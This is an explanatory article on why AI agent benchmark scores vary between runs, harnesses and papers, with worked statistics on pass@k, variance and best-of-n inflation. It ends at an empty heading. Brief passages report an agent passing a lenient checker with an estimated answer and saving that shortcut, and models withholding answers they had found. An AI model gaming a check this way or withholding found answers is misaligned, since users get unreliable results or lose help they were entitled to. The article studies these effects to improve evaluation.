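An agent's score changes between runs on the same tasks because it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5-mini three times on WebArena's 812 tasks. It completed 54.8% of them on average, but only 43.3% in all three runs. It succeeded once or twice on 22.1%, about 180 tasks. Between runs, new successes on some tasks mostly offset new failures on others, so a single run's score is typically about one percentage point from the average.

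### Where the variation comes from

A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates. One different word early in an episode can lead to a different click and then a different page, which can change the rest of the episode.

Testers can set the model's *temperature* to 0, which makes it always pick the most probable token, but the runs still differ. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, attribute this partly to hardware. A large model runs on many processors at once, and small differences in how they round numbers can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Runs also differ when a page loads slowly, a server returns an error or the browser times out.

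Hajimiri and colleagues ran a plain agent, with no memory, at temperature 0. It attempted WebArena's 187 shopping tasks three times with each of three models:

| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 15.5% |

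Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on the same shopping tasks at the default temperature of 1, and it had mixed outcomes across runs on 20.3% of them. Temperature 0 may therefore reduce the variation, but it doesn't remove it. The models and agents also differ, so the difference may not be due to temperature alone.

Repeating a test captures some sources of variation and misses others:

| Source | Does repeating the test capture it? |
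|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes |
| Hardware differences at temperature 0 | Yes |
| Slow pages, timeouts and server errors | Yes, unless the tester replaces the affected episodes |
| Small differences in simulated physics | Yes |
| A model judge's inconsistent verdicts | Yes, mixed in with the other sources |
| Changes to live websites | Only changes that happen between the runs |
| Task order, for an agent that learns during the test | Only if the tester changes the order |
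| Random choices made during training | Only if the researchers train the agent again |

The last row matters for papers about training methods. Reinforcement learning starts from random choices, so training twice with the same method can produce agents of different quality. Training one agent and testing it three times shows how consistently that agent performs, but not whether the method would produce an equally good agent again, which is usually the more important claim.

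### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe how an agent does over several attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has a probability *p* of completing a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With *k* = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, which papers often call pass@1.

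Suppose agent A always completes the same half of the tasks, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a success rate of 50%. With three attempts, A's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%, but B's pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from *K* attempts at each task, of which *c* succeeded. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Then

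estimated pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

These formulas average over every possible group of *k* of the *K* attempts. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts, there are 10 possible pairs. Three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so the estimate is 0.3 for pass^2 and 0.9 for pass@2. Squaring the success rate of 3/5 would give 0.36 for pass^2, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful attempt to count twice.

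Which measure is more useful depends on how people will use the agent. pass@k is relevant if someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, and if the failed attempts do no harm. These conditions often don't hold on a website, where the agent may already have bought the wrong jacket in a failed attempt. pass^k is more relevant to someone who gives an agent the same chore every week.

Reports should also state which measure they use. For example, the completion rates in *ST-WebAgentBench* are pass@3 figures and would be lower for a single attempt.

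Ye and colleagues report both measures for the same GPT-5-mini agent on three benchmarks. VisualWebArena extends WebArena with tasks that depend on images, and SCUBA tests agents on office work in customer-management software. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed outcomes | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
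| WebArena | 812 | 54.8% | 65.4% | 43.3% | 22.1% | 0.95 points |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 54.9% | 66.3% | 42.4% | 23.9% | 0.94 points |
| SCUBA | 267 | 29.7% | 43.8% | 15.4% | 28.4% | 1.9 points |

On SCUBA, the agent completed nearly 30% of the tasks on an average run but only about half that many every time.

### Splitting the variance

The standard deviation in the last column measures how far a single run's score typically is from the agent's long-run average on the same tasks. To calculate it, let *pᵢ* be the agent's chance of completing task *i*. The result of one attempt has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0 if the agent always passes or always fails the task and is highest, at 0.25, when pᵢ is 50%. The *within-task variance*, *W*, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all tasks.

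With *K* attempts and *c* successes, the estimate of one task's variance is

c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

For three attempts, this is 1/3 if the outcomes are mixed and 0 if they are all the same. WebArena's within-task variance is therefore 0.221/3, or about 0.074. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of one run's score over *n* tasks is

√(W / n) = √(0.074 / 812) ≈ 0.0095

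or about one percentage point. The paper doesn't report the variation in the overall score, but it does give the standard deviation for each of WebArena's sites. Combining these, with a correction for having only three runs, gives about 0.8 points, which is close to the calculated figure.

The calculation from task results is the more reliable of the two because it uses 812 separate comparisons. A standard deviation based on three totals has a 95% interval that runs from about half the measured value to six times that value. Testers who keep the result of every task can therefore estimate an agent's run-to-run variation well from only two or three runs.

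Tasks also differ from one another in difficulty. Let *B*, the *between-task variance*, be the variance of the chances *pᵢ*. The average of pᵢ² is p² + B, where *p* is the overall success rate, so

W = p − (p² + B) = p(1 − p) − B

The two parts therefore add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single episode. On WebArena, the total is 0.248, of which 0.074 (30%) is variation between attempts and 0.174 (70%) is variation between tasks.

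For an average over *n* tasks and *K* runs,

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nK)

More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second.

### More tasks or more runs?

The table applies this formula to the WebArena figures. The first margin applies to claims about similar tasks in general, and the second applies to claims about the tested tasks only.

| Tasks | Runs | Episodes | Margin for similar tasks | Margin for these tasks only |
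|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | 1 | 812 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 271 | 3 | 813 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 812 | 3 | 2,436 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 2,436 | 1 | 2,436 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 812 | 10 | 8,120 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

For a claim about performance beyond the benchmark's own tasks, adding new tasks reduces the margin of error much more than repeating runs. Running WebArena three times reduces the margin only from 3.4 to 3.1 points, while three times as many tasks would reduce it to 2.0. Even unlimited runs of the same 812 tasks would leave a margin of 2.9 points. The 3.4 points for a single run already include run-to-run variation, because the binomial formula uses the total variance. Adding a separate allowance for that variation would count it twice.

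A tester with existing tasks should therefore use all of them before repeating any. The answer can change when someone has to write the tasks. If a new task costs *t* times as much as one episode, the number of runs that gives the smallest margin for a fixed budget is

K = √(t × W / B)

With the WebArena figures, the best number of runs per task is about 2 if writing and checking a task costs ten times as much as running one episode, and 6 or 7 if it costs a hundred times as much. Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on each run of WebArena, or 3 cents per episode, so even a task that cost $3 to write and check would justify several runs.

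Repeated runs are most useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. If both agents vary as much as the GPT-5-mini agent did, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2W/n), or 1.35 points, and a margin of 2.6 points. WebTactix's lead of 1.6 points over OpAgent on the original WebArena is within that margin, so a second run of each could reverse their order. A tester would need about seven runs of each agent to detect a true difference of 1.5 points on these 812 tasks with 80% power. Those runs would cost about $350 with GPT-5-mini.

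Ye and colleagues compared an agent with a memory module to the same agent without one. Over three runs each, the agent with the module scored 1.5 points more on average. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.23 that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With six runs each, the gap was 1.4 points and the probability was 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

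A single run of each agent can also give a misleading comparison. Hajimiri and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to compare their plain agent with one that writes reusable Python functions, on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks. The plain agent scored 20.0%, 24.4% and 22.2% in its three runs, and the other scored 21.1%, 21.1% and 20.0%. The function-writing agent was 1.1 points ahead in the first run but 3.3 points behind in the second.

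A good report gives the average over all runs, the number of runs and the variation between them. Reporting only the best of three WebArena runs would raise the score by about 0.8 points on average.

### Repeated runs on web and desktop tasks

An agent can get the same total score on two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on short tasks that each involve one part of a web page, such as a slider or a date picker. They ran eight combinations of model and interface twice on the same 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% both times, but its result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. In the second run, it must have failed 24 tasks that it had passed before and passed 24 that it had failed.

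The identical totals were partly luck. If each of the 48 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, they would balance exactly only about 11% of the time. Two runs like these would typically differ by about 2 points. Guan and colleagues found that scores in all eight combinations deviated by no more than 1.4 points between runs, and that the models' order under each interface stayed the same. This is good evidence for the large differences in their study, some over 30 points, but not for differences of a point or two.

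The changes were most common on medium and hard tasks, especially those that involve sliders or dragging. A single recorded success on these tasks is the weakest evidence that the agent can do them reliably.

Results on live websites can be about as stable. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, tested agents that must use a browsing history to infer a user's preferences or find a page the user visited before. They ran two models three times at temperature 0, with several kinds of memory. The standard deviation never exceeded 1.4 points, and their own method led every alternative by at least 8.2 points, so run-to-run variation can't explain its advantage.

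Yang and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to changes on the live sites, because the models ran at temperature 0. But Hajimiri and colleagues found plenty of variation at that temperature on simulated sites, which don't change. The variation could also be this large without site changes. With Qwen3.6-27B, the tasks fall into groups of about 765 and 497. If the within-task variance were the same as on WebArena, scores on these groups would have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 points. The measured values for Yang and colleagues' own method were between 0.9 and 1.4.

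These runs also can't show how much a score would change over a longer period as the sites change. Before each round of testing, Yang and colleagues remove or repair tasks that no longer work. This prevents some of the drift, but later scores may be based on slightly different tasks.

The largest study of repeated runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), uses 60,000 recorded attempts at programming tasks. Coding agents don't deal with changing shop pages or simulated physics, so their scores may vary by a different amount between runs than those of web and household agents.

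### Do stronger agents vary less?

In Guan and colleagues' tests, agents with higher success rates usually had fewer tasks whose result changed between runs. The last column gives 2p(1 − p), the share of tasks whose result would change if the agent had the same chance of success, p, on every task. Browser Use gives the model the page's underlying structure as well as screenshots.

| Model and interface | Average success rate | Changed results | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
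|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser Use | 95.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, screenshots | 87.4% | 9.4% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Browser Use | 87.1% | 5.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, Browser Use | 86.7% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Browser Use | 85.4% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, screenshots | 80.6% | 12.2% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, screenshots | 77.0% | 13.7% | 35.4% |
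| GPT-5 mini, screenshots | 52.5% | 17.3% | 49.9% |

The best agent's results changed on one task in 40, and the weakest agent's on about one in six. But an agent that passes 95% of tasks has few failures that could turn into successes. Dividing the third column by the fourth adjusts for this and gives values between 26% and 43%, with no clear trend from weak agents to strong ones. The stronger agents seem to vary less mainly because they find fewer tasks difficult. A very weak agent would also have a stable score, since it would fail nearly every task on every run.

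GPT-6 Astra's results on desktop tasks fit this pattern. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at its low reasoning setting, and it scored 90.8% ± 1.8%. If the 1.8% is a standard deviation, the within-task variance is 0.018² × 50, or about 0.016, which is less than a quarter of GPT-5-mini's on WebArena. The score includes partial credit, which also reduces the variance, so the two agents may differ less in reliability than this comparison suggests.

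Even so, GPT-6 Astra's total varied nearly twice as much as GPT-5-mini's did on WebArena, because it was based on only 50 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues chose these to represent a set of 295, which cut the evaluation time by 84.9%. On all 295 tasks, the same within-task variance would give a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Fifty tasks are enough to tell a 91% agent from a 62% one, but not for closer comparisons. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6%, 0.8 points higher than at the low setting. This gain is less than half the standard deviation between runs at the low setting.

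A high average can also hide occasional failures on many tasks. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its episodes over five runs, its failures could all be on the same 10% of tasks or spread across as many as half of the tasks, so its pass^5 could be anything from 50% to 90%. A user can learn to avoid a few tasks that always fail, but occasional failures across half of the tasks are harder to plan around.

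### Repeated runs in simulated homes

There is less evidence from repeated household tests, partly because the episodes are long and expensive. Before the official evaluation, He and colleagues ran their own tests on all 100 BEHAVIOR tasks three times. Their system fully completed 40.9% of the episodes on average, with a Q-score of 0.613. The private-test results were nearly the same, at 41.2% and 0.615, which suggests that the average was a good estimate of how the system would do on new instances of the same tasks. However, the average doesn't show how much the three rounds differed.

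By the variance formula, the overall success rate on 20 instances of each of 100 tasks should vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points, even if every instance had the same chance of success. The success rate on a single task varies more because it comes from only 20 episodes. If the robot has a 50% chance of success on each, the standard deviation is 11 points. With ten instances per task, it is 16 points, so a change from 7 successes to 4 between rounds would be unremarkable.

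An overall score can stay stable between runs while scores on individual tasks change a lot. A developer who modifies a robot's grasping and then sees one task improve from 40% to 70% should repeat that task before crediting the modification. Repeating one task many times takes much less time than repeating the whole benchmark.

### Agents that learn during the test

The calculations so far assume that the result of one task doesn't affect the next, which isn't true of an agent that keeps a memory. Ye and colleagues tested two such systems. Agent Workflow Memory saves reusable sequences of steps from successful episodes, and ReasoningBank saves short lessons from both successes and failures. The agent reads these notes during later tasks, so an early success or failure can influence hundreds of episodes.

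In one example, an agent had to check whether Duquesne University is within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport, using a map page that sometimes failed to load. When it couldn't get a route, the agent calculated the straight-line distance from the coordinates and used that to estimate the driving time. It answered yes, and the checker passed it because the reply only had to contain "yes". The agent saved the method as a useful lesson and applied it to other map tasks. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the method later, and whether it happened at all seemed to depend on chance.

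A checker's mistake can have the same effect. In another task, the agent correctly reported that a user had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the checker marked it wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then saved a useless note to look for purchases under other accounts. An ordinary false negative lowers the score by one task, but this one could also mislead the agent on later tasks.

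In 17 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks, adding a memory increased the standard deviation between runs. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. If memory made no difference, an increase in at least 17 of 24 independent comparisons would happen about 3% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because both memory systems are compared with the same baseline runs. Each standard deviation also comes from only three runs.

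In WebArena tests with other models, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory can clearly amplify chance events in particular episodes, but these results give further reason to doubt that it usually makes the total score less stable.

The effect of task order is much clearer. Papers on these systems normally present WebArena's tasks in numerical order. The GPT-5-mini agent without a memory passed about 75% of the earliest tasks but less than 40% at some points after task 150, so the usual order gives a learning agent easy tasks first. Ye and colleagues also tried two random orders, with three runs of each:

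| Agent | Usual order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Without a memory, the agent scored 54.8%, and task order shouldn't affect that score because the agent starts every task afresh. ReasoningBank therefore went from a slight improvement in the usual order to a loss of 4 or 5 points in random orders. That is several times the run-to-run variation, and repeating the usual order would not have revealed it. In the first random order, giving ReasoningBank more information, including the scoring rules and failed actions, raised its score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score without a memory.

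The loss was smaller on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without memory in both random orders. Task order can therefore matter a great deal, but memory does not always fail when the tasks are shuffled.

Ye and colleagues gave the memory systems the checker's true verdicts, but in normal use a model judge would have to decide which episodes had succeeded. Hajimiri and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with such a judge on WebArena's shopping tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. According to the benchmark's checker, 52.9% of the episodes that the judge labelled successful were failures, so the agent was saving many of its mistakes as good examples.

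Memory also makes technical faults harder to correct. If a browser crashes during a run by an agent without memory, the tester can repeat that episode alone. If the agent learns from past episodes, later ones may have relied on a memory that lacks the lessons of the lost episode. Hajimiri and colleagues dealt with this by repeating such episodes before the next task began. A tester who discovers the fault only at the end would have to repeat everything that followed it.

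For these agents, a repeated test has to start with an empty memory and go through the whole task set again. Three attempts at one task within the same run would draw on the same earlier events, so they would miss much of the variation. Ye and colleagues' six-run test suggests that three full runs may not be enough either. The gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst scores on the shopping tasks grew from 3.2 points over three runs to 8.0 over six. More runs give more chances of an extreme score, so some growth is expected, but ordinary random variation would be expected to widen the gap by only about half.

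## Why do papers report different scores on the same benchmark?

Repeating a test usually moves a success rate by a point or two, but results from different papers on the same benchmark can differ by tens of points. On WebShop, *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 42.8% for its best agent, *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.5% for its best, and Zhang and colleagues report 80.5%. All three teams trained Qwen models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but they used different training methods and different tests.

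### WebShop settings

| Paper | Goals tested | Catalogue | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2022 | All 500 test goals | 1.18 million products | None in the shop's own rules |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | 256 episodes, in which goals can recur | 1,000 products | 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 128 of the 500, drawn afresh for each of three runs | 1,000 products | 15 |

Testing fewer goals makes a score less certain without pushing it up or down. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is 6.9 points with 128 goals and 3.5 points with 500. Zhang and colleagues' three draws together should cover about 294 different goals.

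Zhu, Liu and colleagues draw eight batches of 32 goals, and a goal can appear in several batches. If the draws are independent, the 256 episodes cover only about 205 different goals. The agent always picks its most probable token, so a repeated goal will usually have the same result. If repeated goals always had the same result, the 256 episodes would be about as informative as 177 separate goals, and the margin of error would be 6.7 points instead of 5.5.

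The size of the catalogue can change the difficulty of the task. A search that returns 50 products covers 5% of a 1,000-product catalogue but only 0.004% of the full one. The target is easier to find in the small catalogue because far fewer products closely resemble it. But if the agent misses the target, the task is harder there because fewer other products meet every requirement. The first effect is probably larger, and running WebShop's first-result baseline on both catalogues would be an easy way to check.

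This affects comparisons with people. Zhang and colleagues' 80.5% is well above the human experts' 59.6%, but the experts searched the full catalogue. The instructions may also differ. Crowd workers wrote the original ones, often in their own words. One that Zhang and colleagues quote ends "with color: red, and size: large, and price lower than 40.00 dollars", which looks like a filled-in template and is easier to match to the buttons on a product page.

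A limit of 15 steps restricts how many products an agent can compare. Buying an item with three options takes at least six actions: a search, a click on the product, three choices and the purchase. An agent that inspects several products first may run out of steps, so a tight limit favours agents that buy early. Showing fewer results per page has a similar effect, because the agent needs more steps to turn pages.

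Papers may differ in how they score a purchase over the price limit. Under the original formula, an agent that missed only the price on an instruction with 11 requirements would still earn 10/11. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe an agent that scored 0 after buying a $55 shirt when the limit was $50. Their software may give no credit for a purchase over the limit, or for any imperfect purchase. Either rule would change the average score but not the success rate. The shirt could also have scored 0 because it was the wrong type of product.

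These settings don't explain all of the gap between 42.8% and 80.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues' untrained model completed 18.2% of the tasks, whereas the untrained models in the other two papers completed 1.6%. If Liu, Liu and colleagues' test were simply harder, their untrained model should have done badly too.

### ALFWorld settings

| Paper | Games | Step limit | Choice of tokens | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
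| Chen and Chen | Seen and unseen | 50 | Most probable | One run |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | Unseen | 30 | Most probable | Mean of three |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seen in the main table, unseen separately | 30 | Random, temperature 0.4 | Mean of three |
| Guo and colleagues | Seen in the main table, unseen separately | 50 | Most probable | Median of three |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Seen and unseen | 50 | Random, temperature 0.6 | Mean of three |

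Trained agents usually do better in familiar rooms. The best 7B or 8B agents in the last three papers scored between 2 and 7 points higher on the seen games than on the unseen ones. Memorising the training rooms may not explain the whole gap, because in Liu, Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B without any ALFWorld training scored 50.0% on the seen games and 39.3% on the unseen ones. Chen and Chen's search script did slightly better on the unseen games, so which set is harder depends partly on the agent.

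A high step limit helps agents that wander, so it can hide a difference in efficiency. Guo and colleagues' main agent won 91.0% of the unseen games within 20 actions and 91.8% within 50. A comparison agent, trained without their alternative goals, won at most 80.6% within 20 actions and 85.9% within 50. The main agent's lead was therefore at least 10.4 points at the shorter limit and 5.9 at the longer one.

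The choice between a mean and a median matters when one run is unusual. If three runs score 84%, 85% and 92%, the mean is 87% and the median is 85%. Whether researchers repeat the training or only the testing matters more. Guo and colleagues take the median of three tests of each trained agent, then average over agents from separate training runs. Zhang and colleagues test one trained agent per method three times, as do Zhu, Liu and colleagues, so their results leave out the variation between training runs.

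The harness also determines what the agent sees and how its commands reach the game. Guo and colleagues show the agent the full history of the game and the list of allowed actions, which can reveal where objects are. Zhang and colleagues show only the last five steps, so their agent may no longer see which cabinets it has already searched. Guo and colleagues pass the agent's typed command to the game unchanged. A harness that corrected small spelling errors would let the same agent win more games.

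### Baselines copied from other papers

When researchers copy a published result into their own table, the score still reflects the settings of the original test. Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both print the same published result for Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO next to their own agents' scores on the 140 seen games. The copied success rate on Look games is 62.5%, which is impossible in a single run on the 13 seen Look games, since 8 wins would give 61.5% and 9 would give 69.2%. The six category rates fit 96 wins in 128 episodes, so the original test probably used a different sample. The two papers also report different overall scores for the copied result. One gives 75.0%, the success rate across all games pooled together, and the other gives 70.7%, the average of the six category rates.

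Scores listed under the same model and training method may come from different agents. For Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO, Zhu, Liu and colleagues report 43.3% on the unseen games and Guo and colleagues report 74.4%. The different step limits are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. In Guo and colleagues' tables, this baseline wins 40.0% of the Heat games in familiar rooms and 87.0% in unfamiliar ones. A single agent is unlikely to do that much better in rooms it has never seen, so the two scores probably come from different training runs or set-ups.

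Researchers can avoid the problem by training and testing the baseline themselves. Zhang and colleagues did this for the unseen games, giving GRPO the same starting model, training budget and test settings as their own method. Their 7B agent beat GRPO by 7.6 points on those games, and beat the copied GRPO result by 12.1 points on the seen games. The gap between the two leads may be partly due to the different games, but the 7.6-point lead is better evidence for the method.

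### What a web harness decides

The harness has even more influence on web tasks. It can give the model a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or its accessibility tree (a structured outline originally meant for screen readers). It also sets which actions the model can take, what happens after an invalid one, and when the episode must stop. Instructions affect scores too. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the right information.

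*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) argues that separate code for each benchmark has led to inconsistent tests and made fair comparison difficult. BrowserGym is an attempt to standardise much of this testing by presenting different benchmarks through one interface. At each step, it gives the agent the goal, the open tabs, the page's code and accessibility tree, a screenshot and any error from the last action.

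The error message can affect what the agent does next. In one example, an agent tries to click Google's search button, but a menu of suggestions covers it. BrowserGym reports the failed click, so the agent can try something else. Without the message, the agent might continue as if the click had worked.

Two agents that use BrowserGym can still work very differently. Each agent's developer decides which parts of the page to show the model, and whether the model acts through ready-made commands, such as a click on a numbered element, or by writing Python code.

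*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, compared agent programs in a preliminary test on 102 tasks. Gemini 2.5 completed 37.3% of them with BrowserGym and 10.8% with ReasonerAgent. GPT-5 completed 50.0% with BrowserGym and 19.6% with a version called BrowserGym Code. Changing the program moved the scores by 26 to 30 points, while changing the model within ordinary BrowserGym moved them by about 13. The test was meant to choose agents for the main study, so the weaker programs may have been poorly suited to these tasks.

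### The same models under two harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) standardises the software that starts the episodes, records every model call and adds up the cost, but it accepts any agent program that provides a simple Python function. Kapoor and colleagues call this program a *scaffold*. It does the part of the harness's work that connects the model to the website.

"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" ran 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Before that, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

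For Online-Mind2Web, HAL uses two scaffolds, Browser Use and SeeAct, the second of which relies on screenshots. The table combines the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard with HAL's *Browser-Use* page, which shows which rows belong to that scaffold. Each result comes from one run of 300 tasks.

| Model | SeeAct: success | SeeAct: cost | Browser Use: success | Browser Use: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Medium | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
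| o3 Medium | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| o4-mini High | 32.0% | $229 | 20.0% | $298 |
| o4-mini Low | 31.7% | $162 | 18.3% | $201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | $292 | 38.3% | $926 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | 36.3% | $237 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | $5 | 29.0% | $9 |

GPT-5 completed 31 more tasks with SeeAct than with Browser Use, at less than a quarter of the listed cost. OpenAI's reasoning models scored 10 to 13 points higher with SeeAct, but the other models scored 2 to 10 points higher with Browser Use.

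The choice of scaffold reverses the order of two leading models. GPT-5 scores 5.7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with SeeAct but 8.0 points lower with Browser Use. The 13.7-point swing has a margin of error of about 11 points if the four results are independent, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain it. All these models date from 2025, so the table is more useful as evidence about scaffolds than as a current ranking.

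Technical faults can also look like differences in ability. While building HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that a change to OpenAI's API had broken several scaffolds for o3 and o4-mini. They also found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that services offering many models may run them at different numerical precision. Two papers that name the same model may therefore have tested different versions of it.

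### Cost beside success

Reporting the cost shows whether an agent completed more tasks by spending much more. Claude Sonnet 4 completed ten more tasks with Browser Use than with SeeAct, but the run cost $1,331 more, or about $133 per additional task. A user might pay that for valuable work but not for finding a cheap pair of shoes.

HAL marks the agents on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning no other agent is both cheaper and more successful. On Online-Mind2Web, these are SeeAct with GPT-5 and both scaffolds with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini completed far fewer tasks than GPT-5 but cost less than $10.

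Some of these costs are too high. According to a notice from 5 October 2026, HAL counted some model responses twice, so some listed costs and token counts are exactly double the true figures. Even if only the Browser Use figure for GPT-5 were halved, to $368, SeeAct would still be cheaper. The leaderboard also ignores discounts for repeated input. It lists $215 for Browser Use with DeepSeek V3, while HAL's page on the scaffold lists the same success rate at $37 and places that agent on the frontier. A useful report therefore gives the token count, the prices and the date as well as the total cost.

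### What to check before comparing two scores

A reader comparing two success rates needs to know:

- which tasks the agents attempted, including the split, any sampling and the size of a shop's catalogue;
- the exact model and its reasoning setting, since Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons;
- what the agent could see, how much history it kept and which actions it could take;
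- the limits on steps, time and spending, and the rules for retries;
- how many runs and separately trained agents the score covers, and how the researchers combined them;
- who or what judged success;
- whether the researchers tested the baseline themselves or copied its score;
- what each run cost.

In the results above, a different ALFWorld split or step limit typically changes the score by a few points, while a different web harness can change it by 10 to 30. A two-point lead in another paper's table is therefore weak evidence if any of these details is missing.

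### A common harness or each developer's best?

A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. In De Chezelles and colleagues' experiment with six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the tasks in one set of office work and GPT-4o completed 8.5%. Both used the same framework, so the gap is much more informative than scores announced separately by two companies. But the HAL results show that a common harness can still favour some models. If HAL had used only Browser Use, GPT-5 would have looked weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.

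Letting each developer choose a harness gives a better estimate of what a finished product can do. Customers use the whole product, and a developer may know how to present pages so that its model understands them. However, the developer may tailor the harness to the benchmark. *WebChoreArena* describes one agent, AgentOccam, as designed specifically for WebArena, with observations and actions that suit language models. Its WebArena score may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar sites. A developer can also raise a score by allowing more steps or more reasoning.

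The better choice of harness depends on the claim. For a claim about models, testing each one with two or three common harnesses is more convincing than using one, because readers can see whether the ranking changes. This multiplies the cost, but HAL's episodes averaged less than $2 each. For a claim about a training method, the old and new agents should use the same harness and settings. For a claim about a product, the developer's own harness is appropriate if the report also includes the cost and the same model's result in a common harness. The difference between the two results shows how much the developer's software contributed.

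## How can choosing among results inflate a score?

Two teams can test the same agent on the same tasks with the same harness and publish different scores if one reports the average of its runs and the other reports the best. The best run is usually partly lucky, so a repeat would probably score lower. The inflation grows with the number of results a team can choose from, and is much larger when the team chooses the best result separately for each task.

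### The best of several runs

If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of *n* runs exceeds the average by a predictable number of standard deviations. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Runs | Average lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
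| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

An agent that averages 80% would therefore score about 81.7% in the best of three runs and 83.7% in the best of twenty.

Some agents' scores vary far more than this. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu and colleagues tested one comparison agent three times on ALFWorld's unseen games. It averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so its best run must have been at least 6 points above the average. The paper reports both the average and the standard deviation, so readers can see how much the runs varied.

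The figures in the table also apply to choosing among prompts or saved versions of a model, if all of them are equally good. If some really are better, part of the winner's lead is real:

expected real lead = measured lead × variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + variance due to chance)

Suppose the true success rates of five prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores would then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the highest would exceed the mean by about 3.3 points on average. Only half the variance comes from true differences between prompts, so on new tasks the same prompt should lead by about 1.6 points. Testing the five prompts still helps find a better one, but the winner's first score is likely to overstate its true success rate.

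### The best result for each task

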